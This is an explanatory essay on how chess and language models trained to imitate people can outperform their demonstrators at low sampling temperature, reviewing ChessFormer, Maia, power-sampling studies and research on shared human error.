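Imagine one specialist each for openings, middlegames and endgames. With 30 legal moves and one best move, the best move gets about 36% of the mixture in every phase of the game, and each other move gets about 2%. The learner that picks the likeliest move is perfect throughout, which none of the three specialists is. (The proposition requires test situations from at least two regions. With only one, the specialist there would already be perfect, leaving nothing to transcend.)

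If the non-specialists share their mistakes, the two players outside their specialty both choose the same tempting move in each position. The learner then assigns the best move a probability of 33% and the tempting one 67%. If the test positions divide evenly among the three phases, each demonstrator is right in a third of them, but the learner at temperature 0 is never right because it always chooses the tempting move.

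It takes less than complete agreement to do this. Let $s$ be the probability that a non-specialist makes the shared mistake, with a random move otherwise. The random moves add the same amount to every action and cancel out of the comparison, so the best move leads only if

$$s < \frac{1}{k-1}.$$

With three specialists, the learner can tolerate a shared mistake as long as fewer than half of the non-specialists make it. With eleven the limit is 10%, and with 101 it is 1%. Adding specialists lowers the limit in this model because each new one knows only one region and is a non-specialist in all the others.

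Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) state in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* that low temperature produces transcendence in this setting as long as the demonstrators' errors are uncorrelated. They add that non-experts often share misconceptions, so real errors are rarely uncorrelated.

In their experiment on the independent case, a real network behaved much as the propositions predict. They gave each simulated demonstrator its own version of a large collection of facts about fictional people and places. Each fact had a fixed chance of being correct in that version, and otherwise got a wrong name of the same type, such as one country in place of another. They then trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on ten million short paragraphs that the demonstrators produced. With 100 demonstrators who each knew only 20% of the facts, the model answered over 80% of the questions correctly at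 temperature 0. At temperature 1, its accuracy stayed close to the demonstrators' own, as Proposition 1 implies.

On a typical fact, about 20 of these 100 demonstrators give the right answer and the other 80 give many different wrong ones. With five demonstrators, typically only one would be right, and its answer would have no more support than any of the wrong ones. The experiment doesn't test shared error, because the researchers drew every demonstrator's mistakes independently.

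### An unusual formula for temperature

In the paper's theory, Zhang and colleagues weight each action by $\exp(p/\tau)$, where $p$ is the action's probability and $\tau$ is the temperature. The usual weight is $\exp(\log p/\tau)$, which equals $p^{1/\tau}$.

Both versions put all the probability on the most likely action as the temperature approaches 0, but they differ a lot at higher temperatures. For the scattered pool at a temperature of 0.25, the usual formula gives the right move a probability of 98%, while the paper's gives it 36%. At a temperature of 1, the usual formula leaves the original probabilities unchanged, but the paper's lowers the right move's probability from 40% to 18%.

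This doesn't affect the four propositions, because Proposition 1 involves no temperature and the others use only the limit. When Zhang and colleagues describe their experiments, they call temperature 1 the original distribution. That is true only under the usual formula, so they presumably used that one to play chess. The formula in their theory section shouldn't be used to predict what a model will do at temperature 0.75.

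### Letters, moves and whole answers

In the theory, an action is a whole move. Zhang and colleagues' chess model writes its moves one character at a time, from an alphabet of 32 symbols, and the temperature applies to each character separately. The move that wins the vote can therefore differ from the one that would win if the temperature applied to whole moves.

Suppose 40% of players would move the queen to d5, which chess notation writes as Qd5. The other 60% would move a knight, with 20% each for Nf3, Nc3 and Ne2. The queen move is twice as popular as any other. But the model first has to choose a letter, and N leads Q by 60% to 40%. Near temperature 0 it writes N, which commits it to a knight move. The crowd's favourite never gets played. (It is the same trouble as an election in which the parties pick the winner first and the candidate afterwards.)

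Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, prove the general point for language models, which write in tokens, the characters or pieces of words that a model predicts one at a time. Let $\alpha = 1/\tau$. Low-temperature sampling adds up the probabilities of all the ways in which a text could go on after a token, and then raises the sum to the power $\alpha$:

$$\Big(\sum_{\text{endings}} p\Big)^{\alpha}.$$

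Sharpening the distribution over whole texts raises each complete text's probability to the power $\alpha$ first and adds up afterwards:

$$\sum_{\text{endings}} p^{\alpha}.$$

In the queen example at temperature 0.5, the character-by-character method starts with Q 31% of the time, while sharpening over whole moves plays Qd5 57% of the time. *Power-SMC* (2026) attributes the difference to rescaling. Ordinary low-temperature sampling rescales the probabilities to add up to 1 after every token, whereas whole-text sharpening does so only once, over complete texts.

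It's hard to guess how often a character-by-character vote and a vote on whole moves would disagree in real chess positions. When a single piece is in danger, most sensible players will want to move that piece, so choosing the first letter on its own does little harm. The two votes seem more likely to disagree in quiet positions with many reasonable moves. Since the chess models do get stronger at low temperature, the character-by-character vote can't be a terrible substitute for a vote on whole moves.

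The gap could be much larger for language models, where answers run to hundreds of tokens. Karan and Du drew approximate samples from the sharpened whole-answer distribution by writing a draft, repeatedly rewriting it from a random point onwards, and keeping or discarding each rewrite according to its probability. This took nearly nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition mathematics problems, the small model Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 49.6% with ordinary sampling, 69.0% at a token-level temperature of 0.25, and 74.8% with their method. Lowering the token-level temperature alone achieved about three quarters of the gain.

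Even that remaining quarter may not come from sharpening whole answers. Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, found that existing methods, including Karan and Du's, don't reach their target distribution with realistic amounts of computing. The methods work more like a search for probable text. On MATH500 with Qwen2.5-7B, a related general-purpose model, low temperature scored 63.1% and the Power-SMC method 70.6%. A crude procedure that wrote 16 answers in parallel and repeatedly duplicated the most probable beginnings scored 70.0%.

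Talwar and colleagues then trained models to match the sharpened distribution directly. Qwen2.5-7B collapsed into giving answers that were far too short. Each additional token multiplies an answer's probability by a number no greater than 1, so short answers have an advantage whether or not they are correct. A version of the model already trained to follow instructions did not collapse, and with it the method scored 78.4%, compared with 75.4% for low-temperature sampling.

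So with free text, even a method that always found the likeliest whole answer would not reliably pick the majority's answer, because length and wording also affect how likely a text is. If 60% of writers give the right answer in twelve equally common phrasings and 40% give a wrong answer in a single phrasing, the wrong answer is the likeliest text, at 40% against 5% for each phrasing of the right one. Chess moves mostly avoid both problems because they are all a few characters long and each has essentially one spelling.

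### One vote per position

Most middlegame positions appear only once in the chess data. A learner that only memorised the records would give 100% probability to the one move it had seen in each, and lowering the temperature would change nothing. Any middlegame vote therefore has to come from generalising across positions.

A toy experiment by Zhang and colleagues shows that generalisation can do this. Five artificial demonstrators sorted random points in a 100-dimensional space into ten classes. The correct rule was linear, and each demonstrator used a version of it with independent random noise added. Each of the 10,000 training points got a label from just one demonstrator, chosen at random, and the points practically never repeat. A linear model trained on these labels still beat the best demonstrator when the demonstrators differed enough and the temperature was low. A linear model is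 too simple to memorise 10,000 labels, so it has to find one rule that fits them all reasonably well, which partly cancels the demonstrators' different distortions.

A chess network is far more flexible, and chess positions that look alike can call for opposite moves. Some evidence suggests that such networks can at least recognise a position when it arises in a new game. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained a similar network on 16 million Lichess games, also one character at a time. None of the 100 games he checked matched a training game by the tenth turn, yet 99.8% of the larger network's moves were legal.

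He then used a linear probe, a simple formula fitted to the network's internal activity, to read the board from that activity. The probe correctly identified the contents of a square 99.6% of the time, compared with about 75% on a network with random weights. When he erased a piece from this internal board but left the text of the game unchanged, the share of the network's moves that were legal without that piece rose from 40.5% to 92.0%. So the network uses the internal board to choose its moves, and two games that reach the same position by different routes can presumably contribute to the same prediction.

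Even when pooling is possible, the pooled answer may not be the one a crowd would have given. Suppose the training games contain twenty positions in which a rook looks safe to capture. In nineteen of them it is safe, and 90% of players take it. In the other it is bait, and only 40% take it, so a majority vote there would leave the rook alone. If the network can't distinguish the bait from the safe captures, it gives capturing a probability of 87.5% in all twenty positions. At low temperature it then captures the rook even when it is bait, an error that most of the demonstrators avoided.

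### Earlier moves reveal who is playing

The last gap is that the theory gives each demonstrator an equal vote in every situation. But the chess model's input is the whole game so far, which contains information about who is playing. After three blunders in ten moves, the next move probably comes from a weak player.

Karvonen found that his network estimates how strong the players are. A linear probe could tell players rated below 1550 from players above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy, compared with 69.3% on a network with random weights. The estimate also affects the network's moves. When he had it continue games that began with 20 random moves, against the weakest level of Stockfish, it won 16.7% of them. When he shifted its internal activity in the direction associated with strong players, it won 43.2%. He tentatively suggests that the random moves look like weak play, so the network continues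 the game at that level.

Recognising the player matters for whole games even at temperature 1. Suppose a game has two moves and a player must get both right to win. Ada always gets the first right and the second wrong, and Bruno does the reverse, so neither ever wins. A copy that chose between their habits at random on each move would win a quarter of its games. This does not contradict Proposition 1, which applies to the score in each situation separately. But a copy that uses the record of the game can identify the player after the first move. It then plays the second move as that player would, so it never wins either.

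When the network can infer from the record who is playing, low-temperature sampling takes a vote among fewer players. If the record identified the player completely, the network would play like a model trained only on that person's games, with fewer of their lapses but all of their habits.

In practice the identification is only partial, and it may help the model. A model at low temperature avoids many scattered blunders early on, so its record comes to resemble that of a stronger player in the data. Its later predictions should then lean towards what stronger players would do. If so, part of the gain from low temperature comes from copying better players rather than from cancelling mistakes.

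## What did the chess experiments find?

The effect was visible on Lichess four years before anyone called it transcendence. In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020) introduced Maia, a family of chess programs that predict human moves rather than search for the best ones. They sorted Lichess games into nine rating bands, from 1100–1199 to 1900–1999, and trained a separate network on 12 million games from each band. Each network takes a board position and gives every legal move a probability. Most engines would then search through possible replies, but searching made Maia's predictions of human moves worse, so Maia plays the move with the highest probability.

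Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues report in *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine* that every version of Maia plays above the level of its training games, whereas a faithful copy should only match it. They compare the lowest version, trained on games by players rated 1100 to 1199, to a committee of 1100-rated players whose idiosyncratic mistakes tend to average out. They add that this version still makes many human-like blunders.

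How much better Maia plays than its demonstrators depends on the pace of the game. On Lichess, the profile of *maia1*, the bot that runs the lowest version, has shown ratings of 1446 in blitz, 1510 in the slower rapid games (roughly 8 to 15 minutes per player), and 1605 in classical games, which are slower still. Those ratings are about 250 to 400 points above the top of its training band.

Maia always plays the move to which it assigns the highest probability, so it acts at temperature 0 and takes a vote on whole moves. The profile ratings can't show that the vote causes the gain because they include no comparison with the same network sampling its moves at temperature 1.

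### Three models with rating caps

Zhang and colleagues made that comparison with ChessFormer, a set of three transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models, with 50 million parameters each. The training games came from the roughly one billion played on Lichess between January and October 2023. Each model trained only on games between players rated below a cap of 1000, 1300 or 1500, and its name includes that cap. Each trained for 100,000 steps of about 125,000 characters, or about 12.5 billion characters of chess notation. The models learned only from this text and were not given the board, the rules or the players' ratings.

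ChessFormer 1000, the model with the lowest rating cap, learned from some of the weakest players on Lichess. According to McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, only 5% of the site's players were rated below 1000 at the time of their work.

Zhang and colleagues rated each model by having it play 100 games against each of three Stockfish levels. They tried temperatures from 0.001 to 1.5. A model that failed to produce a legal move in five attempts lost the game.

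At temperature 0.001, ChessFormer 1000 and ChessFormer 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. They surpassed their caps only at low temperatures, as the propositions about voting predict. ChessFormer 1500 didn't surpass its cap, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to a lack of diversity in its training games. Zhang and Malach describe its rating as similar to that of the players in its data. The three models therefore reached about the same strength, although their demonstrators differed a lot in strength.

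For ChessFormer 1000, this is about 500 points above the cap, a very large gain.

### How reliable are the ratings?

Zhang and colleagues give ChessFormer 1000 a rating of about 1500 at its best temperature in one passage and about 1450 in another. The difference matters little, because 300 games of this kind can't determine a rating to within 50 points. The three Stockfish levels were rated 1552, 1842 and 2142. A player rated 1450 would expect to score about 36 points in 100 games against the weakest level, about 10 against the middle one and 2 against the strongest. Most of the information about the model's strength therefore comes from the 100 games against the weakest level, and chance alone leaves an uncertainty of roughly 60 rating points in either direction.

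The Stockfish ratings are estimates. Zhang and colleagues obtained them by having Stockfish play several hundred games on Lichess against three Maia bots, whose ratings came from their own games on the site. They put the uncertainty at 45 to 59 points. An error in these ratings would shift the ratings of all three models by similar amounts at every temperature, so it couldn't create a difference between temperatures, but it could make a model look further above its cap than it is.

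There are other reasons for caution about the comparison with the cap:

- Lichess keeps separate ratings for each pace of play, and one and the same Maia bot differed by about 160 points between blitz and classical.
- A weakened engine makes different mistakes from a weak human. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg found that versions of Stockfish with limited search depth predicted only 33% to 41% of human moves, and did better on strong players' moves than on weak players'. A rating that a model earns against Stockfish may not hold against people.
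- Human ratings include games that people lost because their time ran out, and Zhang and colleagues describe no time limit for ChessFormer.
- Some of the players listed below 1000 were probably stronger than their rating on the day, so the best demonstrator's true strength may lie somewhat above the cap.

None of these seems large enough to explain a gap of 450 points, even if several work in the same direction. The result for ChessFormer 1300 is less secure because its gap is only about 200 points. Maia offers some independent support, since its bots earned their ratings in ordinary Lichess play and the lowest-rated one shows a gain of similar size. The most direct test would be a match between ChessFormer 1000 and people rated just under 1000.

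### The network's own mistakes

Some of ChessFormer's bad moves at temperature 1 may come from the model itself rather than from the players in its data. A fairly small network that has to reconstruct the board from text will give some probability to moves that hardly anyone would play, and to some that break the rules. If such moves get 2% of the probability at each turn, a model sampling at temperature 1 will play at least one of them in more than half of games that last 38 moves. Lowering the temperature removes these errors along with the human ones, so the improvement between temperatures 1 and 0.001 overstates how much human error the vote removes.

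Illegal moves are probably a small part of the problem. Karvonen's similar network produced legal moves 99.8% of the time, and a model sampling at temperature 1 gets five different attempts at a legal move. Near temperature 0, the five attempts will be nearly the same, so the five-attempt limit is a greater disadvantage there, even though that setting gave the best results.

Legal but senseless moves may matter more. *Amadeus* (2026), a study in which models of different chess players play each other, used plain sampling at temperature 1 only for early diagnostics. For the reported games, the researchers limited each model to its five most likely moves and adjusted their probabilities to make the play stronger. They used the smallest adjustment they had tested that met their standard of human-comparable strength. The need for an adjustment suggests that plain sampling from an imitator produces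 weaker play than the people it copies. The adjustment also made the modelled players harder to tell apart, as one would expect if it removed some of their personal habits along with the errors.

This objection weakens the comparison between temperatures, but not the comparison with the cap. If a lower temperature removed only ChessFormer 1000's own errors, the model would play about as well as a typical player in its data. To play far better than the best of those players, it must also avoid mistakes that the players make.

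### Where the improvement comes from

Zhang and colleagues then asked whether a lower temperature helps a little in most positions or a lot in a few. They measured this with a quantity they call "favor." For a position $x$, it is the expected reward of a move at the lower temperature $\tau$ minus the expected reward of a move at temperature 1:

$$F(x) = r_x(\hat{f}_\tau) - r_x(\hat{f}_1).$$

The reward is Stockfish's estimate of the chance of winning. The positions came from 100 games that ChessFormer 1000 played at temperature 0.001 against the weakest Stockfish level. For every move the model made, the researchers sampled 100 alternatives from it at temperature 1 and evaluated those too. This compares the two temperatures in the same positions, so it can detect differences far too small to show up in a rating.

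| Temperature | Average chance of winning | Model plays engine's first choice | Model's move is in engine's top three | Model's move is in engine's top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.80% | 22.6% | 44.0% | 56.3% |
| 0.75 | 38.79% | 25.1% | 47.8% | 60.4% |
| 0.001 | 39.95% | 29.6% | 54.3% | 66.9% |

Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 gains an average of 2.15 percentage points per move, with a margin of error of 0.17. Zhang and colleagues found that this gain comes mainly from relatively large improvements, some above 5 points, in a small share of positions. That makes sense because many chess positions offer several moves of similar value, so it hardly matters which one the model draws.

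A favor of 5 points is more serious than it may sound, because it is an average over all the moves the model might have drawn at temperature 1. For example, the model could have had a one-in-ten chance of a blunder that would lose 50 points. Since it plays only one move, it would lose either all 50 points or none.

The gains can't be added up over a game. At 38 moves per game, 2.15 points per move would come to 82 points, but a player rated 1450 expects to score only about 36 points in 100 games against this opponent. Stockfish's evaluations are based on good play from both sides, but in games between weak players a good move often counts for less because the player who gained an advantage soon loses it.

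The average favor of 2.15 points also combines gains and losses. In a position where most players prefer the same wrong move, lowering the temperature makes that move more likely, so the favor is negative. Gains outweighed these losses across the 100 games, but the average doesn't show how large the losses were. Even at temperature 0.001, a third of the model's moves were not among the engine's five best. Some of those were surely playable, but the low win rate suggests that many were not.

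In one position that Zhang and colleagues illustrate, the queen can capture either a bishop or a rook, but both captures lose the queen on the next move. A quieter queen move avoids immediate danger but misses a free pawn. As the temperature falls, the model settles on a move that takes a pawn and gives check, because it had assigned the two captures some probability, but less than it gave this move.

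The researchers picked this position and a few others from the extreme end of the favor distribution, so these examples illustrate how the vote can help but not how often it does.

### Two tests outside chess

Two smaller experiments extend the idea beyond chess. One is the toy model of five artificial demonstrators who sort points by noisy versions of a correct rule. If the correct rule is $W^*$, a table of numbers, demonstrator $i$ uses

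$$W_i = W^* + \xi_i.$$

The numbers in $\xi_i$ are independent random noise, and the researchers controlled their size. Each demonstrator then applies its own rule the same way every time, without the lapses of attention a chess player has, so the only errors that averaging can cancel are differences between demonstrators.

The trained model could still beat the best demonstrator. This clearly demonstrates that averaging can remove independent errors, because the design guarantees that the distortions are independent. The experiment didn't include a distortion common to all five demonstrators. With one, their rules would be $W^* + c + \xi_i$, and the model would presumably learn something close to $W^* + c$, so the common part $c$ would remain, like the bias $b$ in an average of estimates.

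In the other experiment, Zhang and colleagues tested reading comprehension. They gave several existing language models, with 163 million to 7 billion parameters, questions about Wikipedia passages from a dataset called SQuAD 2.0. They scored the answers by exact match with the reference answer, by word overlap with it, and by asking another language model whether the two meant the same thing. The models did better at lower temperatures.

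This is weak support for the mechanism found in chess, although Zhang and colleagues present it as broader evidence. The models had not learned the task from a known group of people with recorded scores, so there was no best demonstrator to compare them with. The test also doesn't separate human errors from the models' own. An answer in SQuAD is usually a short phrase, and a single badly chosen word can spoil it, so any method that avoids unlikely words should help. The results show that low temperature improves answers on this kind of task, but they don't show transcendence.

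### A modest claim under a grand name

Some readers thought the name "transcendence" overstated the result. In the LessWrong discussion *Linkpost: Transcendence*, one commenter called it "a simple ensemble effect" and asked whether Galton should have said that his crowd "transcended" when it guessed the weight of an animal. The commenter is right that the mechanism is the familiar averaging of scattered errors. The chess result still adds something to Galton's, because for most middlegame positions the network had only one player's move and had to infer from other games what other players would have done.

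Zhang and colleagues write that their work offers no evidence that a model can find solutions beyond what a human expert could devise. They describe what they show as "just denoising of errors." Their data fit that description, since the best ChessFormer ratings are close to the Lichess average, a level at which millions of people play.

### Chess imitation in 2026

*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) introduced Maia-3, which predicts human moves more accurately than the original Maia. On a test set of about 884,000 positions from human games, its largest version, with 79 million parameters, predicted the player's move 57.1% of the time. The original Maia predicted 51.6% of the same moves, using the version closest to the player's rating. Maia-3's input includes the current board, the seven positions before it and both players' ratings. A better imitator of 1100-rated players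 also predicts more of their blunders, so a higher score doesn't mean stronger play.

The 2026 Chessformer and the 2024 ChessFormer are unrelated, except that both are transformers for chess. The newer system takes the squares of the board as input, while the older one takes the text of the game. Monroe and colleagues also built a Chessformer network into Leela Chess Zero, a leading engine, which then beat Stockfish in several computer tournaments. That network learned from games Leela had played against itself using search, so its wins are not evidence that copying people can produce a champion.

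In principle, Maia-3 would make it easy to repeat the temperature experiment without illegal moves or moves spelled out letter by letter. The released code, CSSLab's *Maia-3*, lets the user set the player's rating and the temperature, and a temperature of 0 selects the most likely move. But Maia-3 learned from players of all levels, so if it played unusually well with the rating set to 1100, some of its strength might come from the games of much better players.

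Research on its predecessor, Maia-2, shows that this concern is real. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) studied positions in which Maia-2 blunders at a low rating setting but finds the best move at a high one. They trained simple classifiers to detect 172 chess concepts, such as a threat to a particular piece, from the network's internal activity. The classifiers were right about 96% of the time, with little difference between rating settings. When the researchers retrained only the network's last layer to choose the best move, the share of best moves at settings below 1200 rose from 14.4% to 82.8%.

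So when Maia-2 imitates a weak player, the network still contains much of the information it needs for a better move. The gains from retraining are not transcendence, because the retraining used the correct moves as its target, which ordinary imitation doesn't provide. They do show why the rating caps in the 2024 experiment matter. ChessFormer 1000 learned only from games by players rated below 1000, so any improvement over those players must have come from their own games.

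## How much of chess players' error is shared?

ChessFormer 1500 learned from better players than ChessFormer 1000 did, but it was no stronger and only matched the best of its demonstrators. If a low temperature removes independent mistakes, something else limited ChessFormer 1500, perhaps mistakes that its players shared.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that a 1000-rated player is like a noisy 1500-rated player, but that a 1500-rated player is not like a noisy 2000-rated one. A noisy 1500-rated player would have much the same idea of a good move as a real one, but would more often fail to play it. A vote among such players removes the noise and leaves the moves a 1500-rated player would choose. But if a 2000-rated player knows things that hardly any 1500-rated player knows, a vote among 1500-rated players can't add that knowledge.

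If this is right, ChessFormer 1500's failure suggests that most of the gap between a 1500-rated player and a top engine comes from error or ignorance that players at that level share.

The explanation seems too simple. Players rated 1500 also leave pieces where the opponent can take them for free, presumably at different moments. A vote among them should therefore play at least slightly better than a single 1500-rated player, and the ratings are too imprecise to rule out a small gain. The training set also had a maximum rating but no minimum, so it included much weaker players. A model that plays at 1500 is better than the average player in that set, even if it is no better than the best.

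### Measuring disagreement

To test their explanation, Zhang and colleagues measured how much players disagree about what to do in the same position. If $f(y|x)$ is the share of players who choose move $y$ in position $x$, and $|\mathcal{Y}|$ is the number of legal moves, the normalised entropy is

$$H(x) = \frac{-\sum_{y} f(y|x)\,\log_2 f(y|x)}{\log_2 |\mathcal{Y}|}.$$

The normalized entropy of the players' moves is 0 if everyone plays the same move and 1 if the players spread evenly over all the legal moves. Dividing the entropy by the logarithm of the number of legal moves makes positions with few legal moves comparable to positions with many.

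Zhang and colleagues sampled a million games from each training set and kept the positions with more than 100 recorded moves. That left 2,681 positions for the set capped at 1000, 3,037 for the one capped at 1300, and 3,169 for the one capped at 1500. Average entropy was highest in the set capped at 1000 and lowest in the set capped at 1500. They conclude that ChessFormer 1500 probably failed because its data lacked diversity.

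The order of the three averages is what they predicted, but entropy measures only disagreement. It contains no information about which moves are good, so it can't distinguish shared knowledge from shared error. Here are four imaginary positions with 30 legal moves each:

| What the players choose | Normalised entropy | Most common move |
|---|---|---|
| 90% the good move, 10% one bad move | 0.10 | good |
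| 10% the good move, 90% one bad move | 0.10 | bad |
| 40% the good move, 10% each of six bad moves | 0.51 | good |
| 20% the good move, 24% one bad move, 7% each of eight others | 0.63 | bad |

Entropy could fall as ratings rise simply because stronger players find the good move more often. That leaves fewer scattered mistakes for a vote to remove, so voting would help less even if the players shared no errors.

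Another weakness is that the measure covers only openings, the start of the middlegame and endgames, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, because most middlegame positions never recur. In the opening, much of the disagreement is a matter of taste among several good moves. The three averages also come from different collections of positions, which may explain part of the difference between them. With only three models, anything that rises or falls steadily with the rating cap would fit the results equally well.

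A more useful test would have an engine check whether the players' most common move in each of the same common positions is a mistake. The share of positions with a mistaken top choice would directly measure how often shared error wins the vote. Researchers could also compare the most common moves in the set capped at 1000 with those in the set capped at 1500. If weaker players are noisy versions of stronger ones, these moves should nearly always match. Zhang and colleagues report neither result.

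### A ceiling near 1500

The results also suggest another possible explanation, though the paper doesn't make this claim. All three models may have ended near 1500 because the network, or the way the researchers tested it, kept any model of this kind from rating much higher. ChessFormer may reconstruct the board from text too poorly to play better than 1500, whoever its demonstrators are. Once the scattered human mistakes are gone, the remaining mistakes could come mainly from the network.

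Illegal moves alone are unlikely to create such a ceiling. At the rate Karvonen measured for his similar network, about 7% of 38-move games would contain an illegal move. Even if it lost all of those games, a model that otherwise played at 1750 would still rate about 1700. Legal moves based on an inaccurate representation of the board could lower its rating more.

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, show how much a transformer can learn about chess from better labels. They also used positions from 10 million Lichess games, but replaced the players' moves with Stockfish's estimates of the chance of winning after each legal move, 15.3 billion estimates in total. The networks learned to predict these estimates. To play, a network scores every legal move and chooses the highest-scoring one, without searching through later moves.

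The largest network, with 270 million parameters, reached a rating of 2895 in blitz games against people on Lichess, but only 2299 against other programs. The second rating is more comparable to ChessFormer's, which also comes from games between programs. Even the smallest network, with 9 million parameters, reached 2054 against programs. It is less than a fifth of ChessFormer's size, so a lack of parameters cannot explain why ChessFormer reached only 1500.

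Better labels are only one of the differences between the two projects, though:

- The input to Ruoss and colleagues' networks describes the current board, so they don't have to work it out from a list of moves.
- They choose only among legal moves, and score each one separately.
- They trained on about 41 billion examples, each with an engine's estimate attached, while ChessFormer trained on about 12.5 billion characters of text.
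- When a network rates its five best moves as almost certain wins, Stockfish checks them and, if it agrees, picks the move. This keeps the program from dithering in won games.

Text input doesn't limit a model to a rating of 1500 either. Ruoss and colleagues also tested GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, an OpenAI language model that received the games as text, and it reached 1755 against programs, though it is thousands of times larger than ChessFormer.

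In a side experiment closer to ordinary imitation, Ruoss and colleagues trained a 9-million-parameter network to copy only Stockfish's best move in each position. Stockfish was the only demonstrator, so there was no human error to copy. This network solved 65.7% of a set of chess puzzles, compared with 83.3% for one that learned the estimates for all moves. They attribute most of the gap to the amount of data, since each position has only one best move but about 30 legal moves to evaluate. GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct solved a similar share of puzzles, 66.5%, so the copying network might also play above 1500. But puzzles are a rough guide to playing strength, and the copying network has no rating.

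Two changes to the ChessFormer experiment would help separate the explanations. Researchers could keep the network, the text and the human games, but train the model to predict Stockfish's choice at each turn instead of the player's. If it reached 2000, the human moves would be responsible for the ceiling, rather than the network or the test. If it stopped near 1500, the result would be less clear, because Stockfish's moves may be harder to predict than people's. Researchers could also use the original human moves to train a larger network that takes the board position as input. This model should also stop near 1500 if shared error is the limit, but play much better if ChessFormer's network is the limit.

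### Positions in which many people go wrong

In endgames, researchers can study human error without relying on an engine's judgement. For positions with few pieces, computers have worked backwards from every possible final position and recorded the result of perfect play. The resulting tables show with certainty whether a move throws away a win or a draw.

In *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016) used these tables to check human moves in positions with at most six pieces. They counted a move as a blunder if it turned a win into a draw or a loss, or a draw into a loss. Their data contained 24.6 million decisions from amateur games on the Free Internet Chess Server, with three minutes per player, and 880,000 from tournaments between the world's strongest players.

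A position's "blunder potential," the proportion of its legal moves that are blunders, affected the blunder rate more than the player's strength did. An increase of 0.2 in blunder potential raised the amateurs' blunder rate by more than a 600-point drop in rating did. Players rated 2700 blundered more often at a blunder potential of 0.9 than players rated 1200 did at 0.3.

The researchers then trained a program to predict whether a player would blunder, using a sample in which half the moves were blunders. The program was right 75% of the time when it used features of the position, but only 55% of the time when it used the two players' ratings. Adding the ratings to the position features did not improve its predictions. So people tend to blunder in the same positions, which means their errors are far from independent.

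Frequent blunders make a vote fail only if many players choose the same wrong move, and the blunder rate doesn't measure whether they do. Anderson and colleagues found that the amateurs' blunder rates fit quite well with a simple rule in which a player is 15 times as likely to choose any given safe move as any given blunder. In a position with one safe move and nine blunders, players following this rule would blunder 37.5% of the time. The safe move would still get 62.5% of the votes and each blunder only about 4%, so a large crowd would choose correctly virtually every time.

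The rule describes how often people blunder, and real players surely don't spread their blunders so evenly. Some blunders should be more tempting than others because their punishment is harder to see. In positions with only one safe move, Anderson and colleagues did find that players blundered more often when a larger share of the opponent's replies would fail to punish the blunder. But in positions with only one blunder, the relationship reversed, and they leave the reason as an open question.

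They also looked at positions that came up thousands of times, so that only the players differed. In the 25 positions with more than 500 blunders each, predictions of who would blunder based only on the player's rating were correct 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Skill therefore matters, but much about who blunders in a given position remains unpredictable, as it would if lapses were partly random.

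In some of the most common positions, stronger players blundered more often than weaker ones. In the researchers' examples, the player to move has a forced win and can't do worse than draw, so the researchers see no reason for anyone to blunder on purpose. Random carelessness is also a poor explanation, because it should become rarer with skill. It is more plausible that stronger players have learned a rule of thumb that usually works but fails in these positions, though the study doesn't test this. A vote could preserve the errors caused by such a shared habit, and adding stronger demonstrators would make them more common.

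### Do different crowds make the same mistakes?

The Maia networks allow comparisons between crowds of different strength, since each network's choice approximates a vote among players in one rating band. If several networks fail in the same position, a mistake probably won the vote in each of their rating bands.

In *Testing Maia's Puzzle Performance*, the Lichess blogger jk_182 set out to grade mistakes by finding the weakest Maia network that avoided them. But in most of the positions the blogger first tried, either all the networks found the right move or none did, and sometimes a lower-rated network found it when higher-rated ones didn't. The blogger then tested three of the networks on 20,552 puzzles, each of which people had attempted at least 20,000 times on Lichess.

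| Network's training band | Puzzle rating, full solution required | Puzzle rating, first move only |
|---|---|---|
| 1100–1199 | 1336 | 1411 |
| 1500–1599 | 1362 | 1434 |
| 1900–1999 | 1363 | 1435 |

The demonstrators' ratings differed by 800 points, but the networks' ratings differed by less than 30. This fits the idea that weaker players favour much the same moves as stronger ones but make more random errors. It would also extend that idea to players rated above 1900, whereas Zhang and colleagues suggested that it fails above 1500.

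It is also consistent with a limit on how well the networks can play. People rated 1900 often solve a puzzle by working through the replies to a move, which a network that doesn't search may be unable to copy. The blogger notes that the lowest and highest Maia bots were also within 200 points of each other in ordinary games on Lichess. With the lowest bot at roughly 1450 to 1600, the highest would play worse than the players it learned from. Maia is given the board position and plays only legal moves, so neither illegal moves nor having to reconstruct the board from text can explain why its networks are so close in strength.

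The puzzle results are at best suggestive evidence of shared human error. They come from an informal blog post that gives no count of the positions in which all the networks failed. The networks would agree on very easy and very hard puzzles in any case. The networks also share a design, so some of their common failures may come from the design rather than from the players.

Shoresh and Loewenstein (2025), in *Modeling the Centaur*, compared the Maia network for 1900-rated players with networks from Leela Chess Zero, which was trained without human games. They collected 10,000 positions in which Maia and Leela recommended different moves, and checked for three biases that chess writers attribute to people. Maia captured pieces, gave check and castled more often than Leela, and made fewer moves on the edges of the board, as those writers would predict. But it was no less likely than Leela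 to move pieces backwards, which was the third bias.

These preferences remain after something close to a vote, which suggests that many players share them. But they may not be errors, since capturing is often right and Shoresh and Loewenstein compared Maia with Leela, not with the best move.

Another of their results shows that Maia and Leela often go wrong in different positions. When the two networks were about equally strong, each scored between 35 and 40 points per 100 games against a weakened Stockfish, and choosing between their moves at random gave a score between theirs. Shoresh and Loewenstein then built a selector that tried out both moves against the actual opponent and kept the one that led to the better result. This raised the score to 80. Part of that gain comes from the selector seeing in advance how each move would turn out, which no real player can do. Still, it could only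 choose between the two recommended moves, so in many important positions one network must have recommended a good move when the other did not.

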